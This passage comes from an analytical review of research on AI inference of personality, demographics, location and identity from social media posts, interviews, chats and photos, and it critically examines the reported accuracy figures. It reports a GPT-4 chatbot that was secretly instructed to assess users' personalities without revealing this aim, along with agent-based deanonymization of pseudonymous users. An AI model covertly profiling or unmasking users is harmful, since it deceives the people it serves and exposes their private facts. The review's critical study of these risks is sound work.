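The 100-statement questionnaire had alphas between 0.84 and 0.93 for the five traits, averaging 0.90. If the model's 0.56 is corrected only for error in the questionnaire, the uncorrected figure is roughly 0.56 × √0.90, or 0.53. On the same assumption, the friends' 0.49 becomes about 0.46.

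Without the correction, the friends' figure may have fallen much further. Two statements per trait measure a friend's opinion poorly. In the interview study by Zhu and colleagues, the 10-statement test had alphas from 0.43 to 0.69. If the correction for friends covered error in both forms, and the short form had a reliability of 0.56, the middle of that range, the uncorrected correlation would be about 0.35, which is the average Connelly and Ones found for friends without any correction.

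The friends' short form is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears. Without correction, it would have seriously handicapped the friends, because the comparison would have mixed up what they know with how badly ten statements record it. Correction can remove the random error but can't restore what the form left out. Conscientiousness, for example, includes tidiness, punctuality and persistence, and two statements cannot cover them all. A friend who knows that someone is untidy but always finishes a job has no good way to record it.

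The uncorrected figures matter more for practical use, because a company that applies the model and a person who asks a friend both get a judgment with its errors included.

### How even the contest was

The model also had the advantage of training on tens of thousands of examples, from which it learned how people with particular Likes answer this questionnaire. Friends had no such training and had to guess how a vague statement would apply to the person. A friend who thinks openness means sociability, for example, will rate it inaccurately even if they know the person very well. Nobody knows how much friends would improve if they first compared a few hundred of their own judgments with the right answers.

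The comparison also depends on which humans take part. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* collected 1,554 informant ratings of 921 people through a free online survey. Agreement with self-reports was between 0.63 and 0.72 for four of the five traits, well above the model's 0.56, but only 0.42 for openness. Participation was voluntary, which probably favoured people with informants who knew them well. Openness, the trait on which informants agreed least with self-reports, was the one that Likes predicted best in 2013. It includes taste in films, books and music, which a list of Likes can record better than a friend remembers.

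Rohrer and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 myPersonality users aged 14 to 29. Agreement between self-reports and other people's ratings rose with age for every trait except extraversion, where it stayed the same. The app's users were young on average, so they may have been harder for friends to judge than older adults would be.

Later research also casts doubt on whether computers generally judge personality more accurately than people do. The 2024 meta-analysis favoured human judges, though the humans and the models judged different people. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 articles published from 2017 onwards. They found only 44 with a stated separation of training, tuning and testing, and could compare 24 of those on a single scale. The highest credible correlations with self-reports were between 0.42 and 0.48,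 depending on the trait. The 2015 model scored above that range, probably partly because of the correction for attenuation, the long questionnaire and the unusually large training set.

### What the inferred scores measure

The model's lead, whatever its size, measures only how well it matched self-reports, and the model and the friends matched different parts of those reports. According to Hogan Assessments, friends' ratings still correlated at 0.42 with self-reports after controlling for the computer's judgment, and the computer's judgment at 0.38 after controlling for friends' ratings. Friends are slightly ahead here, so these figures probably don't come from the same calculation as 0.49 and 0.56, and Hogan does not explain the difference in its post. They still indicate that a friend and a list of Likes contribute largely separate information.

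The reviewer's explanation is that a Like is itself a kind of self-report. People choose what to endorse in public, and the model links these choices to how they describe themselves in a questionnaire. On this view, Likes reveal identity (how people see themselves and want others to see them) more than reputation (what others think of them). The objection is partly convincing, but it applies less to records that people don't compose for an audience, such as phone logs. It also doesn't explain how Likes could predict substance use better than self-reports do.

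A model's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on what its predictions are compared with. Novikov and colleagues describe research in which models predicted the personalities of 300 users of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, from their favourite pictures. In one of the studies, predictions correlated at 0.22 to 0.28 with users' self-reports but at 0.54 to 0.70 with strangers' ratings. Novikov and colleagues attribute such gaps to the model and the raters usually relying on the same material. The model had learned what impression a collection of pictures makes, rather than how its owner answers a questionnaire.

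A second concern is that the five predicted scores may not describe five separate traits. In two studies that published the necessary figures, predicted traits correlated with one another more strongly than self-reported traits did. In another study, which used an existing tool to score software developers, two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in the five predicted traits. This is plausibly because every prediction draws on the same few facts about a person, such as age and gender. Someone who acts on a predicted "agreeableness" score could therefore be acting on predicted extraversion or age.

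In *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment*, Tay, Woo and colleagues (2020) raise the related question of whether a trait helps to produce the behaviour behind its score, as it should if the score measures the trait. Questionnaires are designed with this in mind, since stressed people should agree that they get stressed easily. A model needs only a correlation, so it can rely on proxy cues such as the Like for curly fries, and its accuracy figure doesn't show whether it is using these or Likes that the trait helps to produce.

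Novikov and colleagues found few checks of this kind. Almost every study they reviewed tested only whether predictions agreed with the questionnaire or with human raters. Only one checked whether predictions repeat when the same people supply new data, and it used brain recordings rather than digital footprints. Its predictions were less consistent than self-reports. None tested whether predicted scores add information beyond other measures.

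These gaps matter because most users of a personality score want it for something else, such as predicting how a person will work or spend. Suppose that self-reported conscientiousness correlates at 0.30 with some outcome, and that a model's predictions correlate at 0.56 with the self-reports. If the model's errors have nothing to do with the outcome, the predictions will correlate with it at 0.56 × 0.30, or only 0.17. If the errors are related to the outcome, the correlation can be anywhere in the range

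0.56 × 0.30 ± √((1 − 0.56²) × (1 − 0.30²))

which runs from −0.62 to 0.96. The extremes are unrealistic, but the range explains how the 2015 scores could be an imperfect copy of the self-reports and still predict substance use better. It also means that a known link between a trait and an outcome doesn't automatically carry over to the predicted version of the trait. Novikov and colleagues cite a comparison of real measures by Carlson and Herdman (2012). When two measures of the same trait correlated at 0.3, their correlations with an outcome differed by less than 0.1 in 45% of cases, so in the other 55% the difference was at least that large.

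Some researchers treat the gap between predicted and self-reported personality as informative. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* compared the 2015 study's Likes-based scores for 9,327 people with their self-reports. A close match counted as a sign that users present themselves on Facebook as they see themselves, and these users tended to report greater well-being. This reading assumes that the gap reflects how people present themselves, but much of it is ordinary prediction error, which tends to be larger for people with unusual personalities because regression pulls predictions towards the average.

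## Personality from written and spoken language

Posts, essays, interviews and chats preserve what people chose to say and how they said it, whereas a Like records only that someone endorsed a page. Early programs for estimating personality from text counted how often a writer used words from fixed lists, such as words for anger or family, and related the counts to questionnaire scores. Such counts ignore context, so "I was happy" and "I was never happy" score the same for happiness. Schwartz and colleagues (2013) instead searched Facebook messages for any words and phrases that correlated with a trait. Park and colleagues (2015) likewise trained a model on the language of Facebook users.

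Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, put the accuracy of Park's model at 0.26 to 0.41, with an average of 0.37, and tested how close a language model could come zero-shot. Their sample was 1,000 adult users of the myPersonality app who had completed the 100-statement questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each user's latest 200 updates in batches of 20 and asked them to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each trait. GPT-4's ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.31 on average, from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. GPT-3.5's correlations averaged 0.27.

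GPT-4 thus came close to the trained model, and most of the correlations were near their maximum well before the 200th update. Women in the sample described themselves as more neurotic than men did, but the models' ratings showed no such difference. Both models rated women higher than men on the other four traits, although in the self-reports women were higher on only one of those four, agreeableness. Within each sex, the models ranked people about equally well.

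### Conflicting results since 2025

In later studies with newer models, agreement with self-reports ranges from near zero to as good as a friend's. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) reported the most favourable result in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. Seven commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, scored spontaneous streams of thought and short daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports as well as or better than several established benchmarks did, including ratings by other people and models trained for the purpose. Averaging the seven models' scores gave the best agreement. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

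The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, says that the study included more than 160 people and that the models often matched self-ratings better than friends or family do. It later says that the study did not test how the models compare with friends or family. The figures for friends and family come from other studies, with different participants. These benchmarks vary so much that a model can match self-ratings better than friends did in one study but worse than friends did in another. In the pooled data of Connelly and Ones, a single friend's ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait, while informants' ratings in one online sample correlated at 0.63 to 0.72 on four of the five traits.

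*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) reports much lower figures from a larger sample. The researchers used two years of Facebook activity by 1,214 Italians, mostly women and mostly aged 18 to 25. They gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a description of each trait and one year of a person's entries at a time, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7. They repeated every request ten times and averaged the answers. When the ratings from both models and both years were combined, their correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion.

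In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) tested GPT-4o on two older collections of text. One contains essays by psychology students who wrote down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes, and the other contains up to 100 tweets from each of 294 people. The table shows these results alongside the zero-shot results of Zhu and colleagues, whose interviews were the earlier example of the common recipe.

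| Study | Material | Questionnaire | Correlations across the five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz, GPT-4 | 200 Facebook updates | 100 statements | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Piastra and Catellani, essays | 20 minutes of free writing | 44 or 60 statements, where known | 0.24 to 0.28 |
| Piastra and Catellani, tweets | Up to 100 tweets | 10 statements | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Marengo and colleagues | Two years of Facebook entries | 10 statements | 0.13 to 0.23 |
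| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | Interviews of about 3,000 words | 10 statements | −0.09 to 0.16 |

### The questionnaire and the subject of the text

All three results with a 10-statement questionnaire are at the bottom of the table. Such short questionnaires tend to be less reliable, which limits how strongly any prediction can correlate with their scores. In the Italian sample, Cronbach's alpha for agreeableness was only 0.32, so even a perfect prediction of the trait would have correlated with the scores at no more than √0.32, or about 0.57.

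Marengo and colleagues therefore also reported correlations corrected for error in the questionnaire. These range from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness and average 0.25, against 0.17 before correction. The same correction raises GPT-4's average in the study by Peters and Matz only from 0.31 to about 0.33, because the 100-statement questionnaire used there is far more reliable. The gap between the two studies shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08, so the short questionnaire accounts for perhaps two-fifths of it. That share may be too high, since alpha tends to understate the reliability of a scale whose two statements deliberately cover different sides of a trait, and an alpha that is too low inflates the corrected correlation.

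Some of the remaining gap may come from the amount of text. The Italians had an average of 94 entries over the two years, less than half the number each myPersonality user supplied. Marengo and colleagues also controlled for age and sex, which other studies usually don't. This probably mattered little, because Peters and Matz made similar adjustments and found no significant change.

The questionnaire's unreliability explains little of the weak interview result. The best zero-shot correlation was 0.16, for conscientiousness, and correcting for unreliability raises it only to 0.19. The weak result is also not just due to the choice of GPT-5 mini. In earlier work on the same interviews, Zhu and colleagues tried four models, including one from Meta and one from DeepSeek, and none of the correlations exceeded 0.27.

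Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difference from Wright's result lies partly in what people talked about. Their interviewers asked each group set questions, so a firefighter described what the job is like, how he copes with it and a frightening incident. The diarists chose their own subject. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), which used the same diary sample, reports that participants had about a minute a day to describe the most significant event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Each participant recorded about 15 diaries averaging 120 words, or some 1,800 words in total. The interviews were longer, so length can't explain why they gave worse results. But the diary instructions asked directly about behaviour and feelings, as a personality questionnaire does.

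Agreement with self-reports seems to depend on how much of the text bears on the trait, not only on whether writers choose their own subject. The students' essays were also streams of thought, but GPT-4o's scores for them correlated with self-reports at less than 0.30. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared writing tasks designed to bring out a particular trait with generic ones. Scores from the trait-specific tasks agreed better with self-reports, and the researchers attributed this to the answers containing more trait-relevant content.

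The timing of the self-report can also matter. When Ringwald and colleagues had models score the diaries for mental health problems, the scores correlated at 0.42 with the participants' own daily ratings from those weeks, but at only 0.28 with a questionnaire from the start of the study. The diaries and daily ratings describe the same two weeks, so both would reflect an unusually bad period that a questionnaire about general character would not capture.

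The studies also prompted the models differently. Wright and colleagues had seven models answer personality questions as the speaker would, then averaged the results. Zhu and colleagues asked a single model directly for five scores. No study varied one of these features while holding the subject, the questionnaire and the participants constant, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Sample size also adds uncertainty. If Wright and colleagues used the whole diary sample of 108 people, a little over 50 remain for the streams of thought. With 55 people, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from 0.15 to 0.60. The Italian study is more than 20 times that size, so its low figures are hard to attribute to chance.

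### Agreement between models

The Italian study measured three things that are easy to confuse: how well the two models agreed with each other, how well scores from one year's posts agreed with scores from the next year's, and how well the scores agreed with self-reports.

| Trait | Between the two models | Between the two years | With self-report, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
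| Openness | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Neuroticism | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Marengo and colleagues take the agreement between models as a sign that both pick up similar signals relevant to personality. It is hard to dispute that the signals are similar, but they may not be relevant to personality. A short calculation shows that the agreement has little to do with the trait as people report it.

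Suppose that the only thing the two models' scores have in common is the self-reported trait, and that everything else in them is unrelated error. The correlation between the models would then be the product of their separate correlations with the trait:

expected agreement = r(model A, trait) × r(model B, trait)

For extraversion, the corrected correlations with self-reports are 0.25 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-4o. If the self-reported trait were the only source of agreement between the two models' scores, they would correlate at 0.07, the product of those two values, but they correlate at 0.83. Among people with the same self-reported extraversion, the scores would still correlate at about 0.82, so nearly all of the agreement comes from something other than the self-reported trait.

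This common element may be a stereotype that both models apply, for example that people who post about parties are extraverted, because they learned from similar text and the researchers gave them the same description of the trait. Human strangers also agree with one another more than with the person they are judging. Alternatively, it may be real information in the posts about how a person comes across, which the self-report leaves out. Researchers could test these explanations by asking the users' friends to rate them, since a match between those ratings and the models' shared impression would mean that the impression was more than a stereotype.

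If the self-reports are roughly right, at least one of the shared tendencies is clearly a mistake. For both years, both models rated people as much less agreeable and conscientious than those people rated themselves. Peters and Matz had found that GPT-4 underrated the same two traits. For conscientiousness, the Italians' combined scores differed from the self-reports by an average of 2.01 points on the 7-point scale, compared with 2.05 for random numbers. For openness, the average error was only 0.98 points, but a model could also have a small error if it gave everyone the sample's average score, without distinguishing between people.

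Averaging across models removes errors peculiar to one model, which is probably why it helped Wright and colleagues, but errors that the models share remain. If each of many models has a correlation r with the self-report and they agree with one another at a, the average of an unlimited number of them approaches

r / √a

Ratings by Gemini and GPT-4o each correlated with self-reported extraversion at about 0.215 before correction. The two models' ratings agreed at 0.83, so adding any number of similar models would raise the correlation with self-reports only to 0.24. Friends' ratings agreed at only 0.38 in the 2015 Facebook study, so each additional friend adds much more new information than another model would.

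A model's consistency with itself is even weaker evidence of accuracy. When Marengo and colleagues submitted the same request repeatedly, the reliability of a single answer ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.89 for GPT-4o, but Gemini was no more accurate.

A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Piastra and Catellani asked GPT-4o to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to every score. For the tweets, its confidence averaged 0.79 for openness, although those scores were slightly negatively correlated with self-reports, and 0.70 for neuroticism, the trait it predicted best. For the essays, it reported higher confidence when it rated someone higher on a trait, and accuracy fell slightly as confidence rose.

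When Chawota and colleagues trained models to reproduce people's direct evaluations of the written answers, instead of the writers' self-reports, the average correlation was 0.83. A model can thus learn very well what impression a text makes on a reader. It predicts self-reports less accurately because that impression differs from how the writer fills in a questionnaire.

### Two years of posts

If personality changes slowly, a good measure of it should give similar results from one year to the next. In the Italian data, scores averaged across both models correlated at 0.44 to 0.60 between two consecutive years. The scores therefore depended more on which year's posts the models received than on which model scored them. Part of any change in the scores must come from what happened to people that year and how they wrote about it.

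Marengo and colleagues see the moderate stability as evidence that traits endure and leave lasting marks in language. But the extraversion scores for the two years had corrected correlations of only 0.23 and 0.25 with the questionnaire. Using the same calculation as for agreement between models, self-reported extraversion alone would produce a correlation of about 0.06 between the years, and the observed correlation was 0.57. People's posting habits are also stable. Someone who shares football news one year will probably share it the next, and any model that associates football with extraversion will give stable scores whether or not the association is right.

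Posts from the earlier year predicted questionnaire scores about as well as posts from the year just before the questionnaire, with correlations for extraversion of 0.21 and 0.19. This would fit with the models picking up something lasting. But people had posted more in the earlier year, 59 entries against 35, and the extra text may have made up for its age.

### The fine-tuned interview model

Models fine-tuned on the interviews agreed with self-reports far more closely than any zero-shot model did. The highest correlation was 0.72, which GPT-4.1 mini reached for conscientiousness. Alpha for that trait was 0.69, which implies a correlation of about 0.86 with a score free of measurement error. Even without this correction, GPT-4.1 mini matched the best correlation that informants reached in the online sample mentioned above, using the text of a single interview.

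One possible explanation is the proxy cue raised earlier. The model may have used the subject of an interview to identify which of the five pooled groups, such as firefighters or patients, the speaker belonged to, and then predicted that group's average conscientiousness. This would work only if the averages differed between groups. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, though they warn that the results may not carry over evenly to any single population.

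How large would the differences have to be? Let g be the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups, and w the model's correlation with the trait among members of the same group. If the model recognises every group and makes the best use of it, its overall correlation R satisfies

R² = g + (1 − g) × w²

If the model is as accurate within groups as Park's model was on Facebook posts (w = 0.37), then for R to reach 0.72, 44% of the variation in conscientiousness would have to lie between the five groups (g = 0.44), which is a lot for a personality trait.

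The distribution of the scores makes this more plausible. Trait scores usually bunch around the middle, but the conscientiousness scores in this sample had a standard deviation of 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, about what it would be if every possible score were equally common. Large differences between the groups, or differences in how the five studies recorded the answers, could produce such a spread. Openness, the trait on which the fine-tuned model failed (with correlations of −0.09 and −0.14), had a standard deviation of only 0.63.

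Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that conscientiousness and agreeableness are expressed more strongly and consistently in language. Results from other material don't fit this well. Conscientiousness was the trait GPT-4 predicted least accurately from the myPersonality users' posts, and in the Italian posts it ranked behind extraversion and openness. Results from the interviews themselves also varied under other methods. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa, a smaller open model from Meta, reached at most 0.35 for conscientiousness and about 0.25 for openness. Llama 2, also from Meta, stayed close to zero for conscientiousness but reached 0.33 for agreeableness.

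Researchers could settle much of this by calculating the correlation separately within each group, or by training the model on four groups and testing it on the fifth. It would be remarkable if the correlation for conscientiousness stayed near 0.72, but a fall to the level of Park's model would mean that the high figure mostly reflected who was in the sample.

Chawota and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models agreed most closely with self-reports and zero-shot scoring least, although every method they tried had some validity. The general advantage of fine-tuning therefore doesn't depend on this dataset, but the size of the gain in the interviews is in doubt.

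### Chatbots that ask the questions

All the studies so far gave the model a finished text. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) let the model steer a conversation. They randomly assigned 566 Americans to different versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. Each participant sent 15 messages and afterwards filled in Soto and John's 60-statement questionnaire. GPT-4 then scored each transcript.

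The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to find out the user's Big Five traits without revealing this aim. Its scores correlated with self-reports at 0.44 on average, ranging from 0.25 to 0.64. A second version, told only to get to know the user, averaged 0.22. The third behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant and averaged 0.12. Whether participants were asked to hold a natural conversation or to use the chatbot as they liked made no significant difference.

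This experiment isolates the effect of content better than any comparison between studies can, because the model, the questionnaire and the pool of participants stayed the same. Changing only the chatbot's instructions nearly quadrupled the average correlation. The higher correlation is within the range of 0.37 to 0.48 that Connelly and Ones found for ratings by a single family member, though their range comes from other people and other questionnaires.

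Participants knew they were talking to an AI system, but not what the study was about. They rated the version that was secretly assessing them as no less natural, pleasant or engaging than the one that was only getting to know them, and they liked both better than the plain assistant. A company could therefore instruct its chatbot to assess users secretly without making the conversation noticeably worse for them.

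A high correlation is less surprising here than it would be for old Facebook posts, because a chatbot that asks people how they spend their weekends is collecting a self-report, which is then compared with another self-report. The correlation of 0.12 for the assistant is the better estimate of what a short exchange reveals when nobody is trying to draw out the user's personality. It is a poor guide to months of daily use, in which people may disclose much more than in 15 messages.

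Newer work supports the same conclusion but adds little certainty. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, four for every trait. One conversation opened with the question of whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The resulting trait scores' correlations with a 50-statement questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion and averaged 0.46. Only 33 people completed the study, so the true correlation for agreeableness could be anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.64.

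Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods statistically equivalent for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism because the average scores did not differ significantly. But a test with 33 people can easily miss a real difference, and even equal averages would not show that the two methods give each person similar scores.

The participants also rated the accuracy of both profiles. They gave the chatbot's and the questionnaire's about 4 out of 5 on every trait, including agreeableness and extraversion, on which the two methods had produced significantly different scores. These ratings are therefore weak evidence that either profile was right.

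## Language models guessing private facts from text

Personality scores are hard to verify because they are usually checked against the person's own questionnaire answers. A person's age or place of residence has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the text or a questionnaire. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine language models on inferring eight such facts about users of Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under a pseudonym. GPT-4 did best, and its first answer matched the researchers' label in 85.5% of cases.

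### Labels made by careful readers

The researchers had to make the labels themselves. They drew 520 random profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, from 381 forums where they expected people to mention personal matters. They read each profile, noted every fact they could establish, and scored each one from 1 to 5 for their certainty and for its difficulty. In difficult cases they could use a search engine. They could also see which forum a comment came from, such as one about Houston, while the models saw only the comments. The work took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels. The main test used the 1,066 labels of which the researchers were at least "quite certain".

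| Fact | GPT-4's first answer matches the label |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Staab and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy as close to human performance, but the human readers supplied the answer key, so they score 100% by definition. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether those answers were true. If GPT-4 was right and the reader wrong, the result counts as an error, and if the same misleading remark fooled both, it counts as a success. The test does show that GPT-4 could reproduce, from the comments alone, most of what people had concluded with the help of forum names and web searches. The researchers estimate that it did this at a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time.

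The labels also cover only part of the sample. Eight facts about 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and the test used about a quarter of them. The 85.5% figure is therefore the accuracy on facts that a careful reader could find in the comments. It doesn't measure accuracy on the other three quarters, and it includes income labels for only 40 people.

### How hints add up

A single remark is sometimes enough for a model to guess a private fact, but more often the hints are weak and scattered. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre, as the user's location.

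Take an invented user who writes over several months that her tram was late, that her daughter is about to start "prep" (the first year of school in some Australian states), and that Christmas was too hot for a roast. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 users of the forum live in Melbourne, and that these remarks are 10, 8 and 5 times as common among them as among everyone else. Each remark multiplies the odds that she lives there:

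(10 / 990) × 10 × 8 × 5 ≈ 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, although any one of the remarks alone would give less than 10%. The multiplication assumes that the remarks are independent. Here "prep" and the hot Christmas both point to Australia, so counting them separately makes the 80% estimate too high.

### Implied facts, group averages and traits

The hook turn implies a fact about the writer, but other guesses rest on group averages. If most people who ask about Linux are men, guessing "man" will usually be right, but it will be wrong for every woman who asks. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) shows how much a model can depend on such averages.

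The researchers collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their answers about themselves. They removed messages in which people described themselves explicitly and gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of each group's members that it correctly identifies. A perfect score is 1.

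| | Always naming the commonest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language someone writes in helps reveal their country, since a person who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names, and any that remained would have made the country easier to guess. The language model was barely better than the simpler model at guessing age.

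Llama identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and its written explanations often cited technical questions as a sign of a male user. It recognised none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also missed almost half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. Guessing from stereotypes in this way exposes private facts about people who fit the stereotype and produces false profiles of those who don't.

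With very little text, models do little better than always guessing the most common answer. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on single Twitter posts, which averaged 92 characters, and checked their guesses about the writers against a survey. Two of the models refused most of the time, whereas in 2023 no provider's models had refused more than about 11% of Staab's requests. The third, Claude, named the right race for 79% of the posts it answered, but 79% of the writers were white, so always answering "white" would have done as well. Claude correctly identified only 17% of the Black writers. It had a small advantage over the most common answer on gender (69% against 54%) and ideology (35% against 31%), and none on the other six attributes.

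Six newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also misjudged age in the small case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), and their stated confidence poorly predicted their accuracy.

Traits such as agreeableness have no external fact to check a guess against. GPT-4 matched the location label for 86% of the Reddit users who had one, but on openness, the trait it rated best in the study by Peters and Matz, it put only about 61 of 100 random pairs of people in the right order. A model can infer a user's city from a mention of a hook turn if it has learned what a hook turn is. Larger models have learned more such facts, which is probably one reason why accuracy on Reddit rose from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest. No comparable fact lets a model infer how extraverted someone is from a remark about a party, because shy people go to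 parties too. Models may therefore keep getting better at inferring facts without getting much better at inferring traits, so a company's demonstration that its model can infer facts does not show that it can also infer traits.

A single profile often combines the three kinds of guess. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), people rated what an AI tool had inferred from their own smartphone data. They called 48.8% of the inferences accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. These ratings need caution, since participants in the chatbot study by Matšenas and colleagues gave similar ratings to profiles that differed.

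### Photographs

Photographs can imply facts in the same way. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used pictures whose clues did not come from any person shown, and found that more capable models inferred more about the pictures' owner. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models could identify where photographs were taken. Accuracy reached 61% on images resembling social media posts, but the models did poorly on generic street views.

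Removing the location data that a camera stores with a picture does not stop a model from guessing where the picture was taken. In a test with 525 ordinary images, *Not Where You Think* (2026) found that the general scene mostly narrows down the region, while precise guesses depend on small, distinctive details. Editing a few of those details made precise guesses much less successful.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that six models clearly outperformed people at inferring 12 attributes from text and images combined. However, the profiles were synthetic. Someone who builds a profile from a list of attributes tends to include clues to those attributes, and real users may leave none.

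### Anonymized text and matched accounts

Standard anonymization software works best on facts that people state outright. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that masked names, places, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from 86% to 55%. For the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest cases but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, because the tool left slang and context in the text. *RAT-Bench* (2026) therefore tests such tools by having a model attack the cleaned text. It also measures how much of the original wording survives, because a tool could protect privacy by deleting everything, which would make the text useless.

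Enough facts about a pseudonymous writer can identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their real identities. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the task to an AI agent with web access. It named the right person for 226 users (67%) and the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct.

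Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were easier to identify than most pseudonymous writers, because they had not been hiding. They expect the rate of wrong names to carry over to real cases, though, so the share of names that are right depends on how many writers are identifiable. If only 100 of 1,000 writers are identifiable and the agent does as well on them as in the test, it names 67 correctly and 7 wrongly. If it also gives a wrong name for 7.4% of the other 900, it makes 67 more errors, and fewer than half of its names are right. Performance also depends heavily on the material. When set strictly enough that 99% of its matches were correct, another of their methods linked 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8% of Reddit users across film forums.

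Some services forward people's questions to an AI company without their names, but these conversations can sometimes still be linked to the people who wrote them. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, compared anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known users. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of people using coding assistants, but for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. The coding group had only about 30 known users. At these settings, the method also wrongly matched 10% of people who were not in the records, so a match is only suggestive evidence of identity. Rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference.

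### What chat assistants store

An assistant's provider usually doesn't need to match accounts, because users log in and their history accumulates under their names. In the histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or state of mind.

Many assistants also keep memories, which are short notes about the user that carry over from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. ChatGPT created 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure, and 35% of the participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT does not store sensitive information unless the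 user asks. GPT-4o sorted the memories into categories, and it agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain.

A chatbot's memory can also change the meaning of what someone wrote. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes ChatGPT turning single questions about symptoms into lasting profile entries. Someone who asks about a parent's symptom could then appear to have it themselves.

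Users can only partly check what AI assistants remember about them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave invented personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The memories that users can view contained about 20% less, on average, than the assistants could recall. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still disclosed some details, including some about health and self-harm, though far fewer than before.

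### Advertising and European law

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the advertisements and posts they see (Roytburg, 2025, in Fortune). EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025) reports that 36 advocates asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop the plan. Instagram's privacy policy still changed on 16 December 2025, and according to Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, it also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user.

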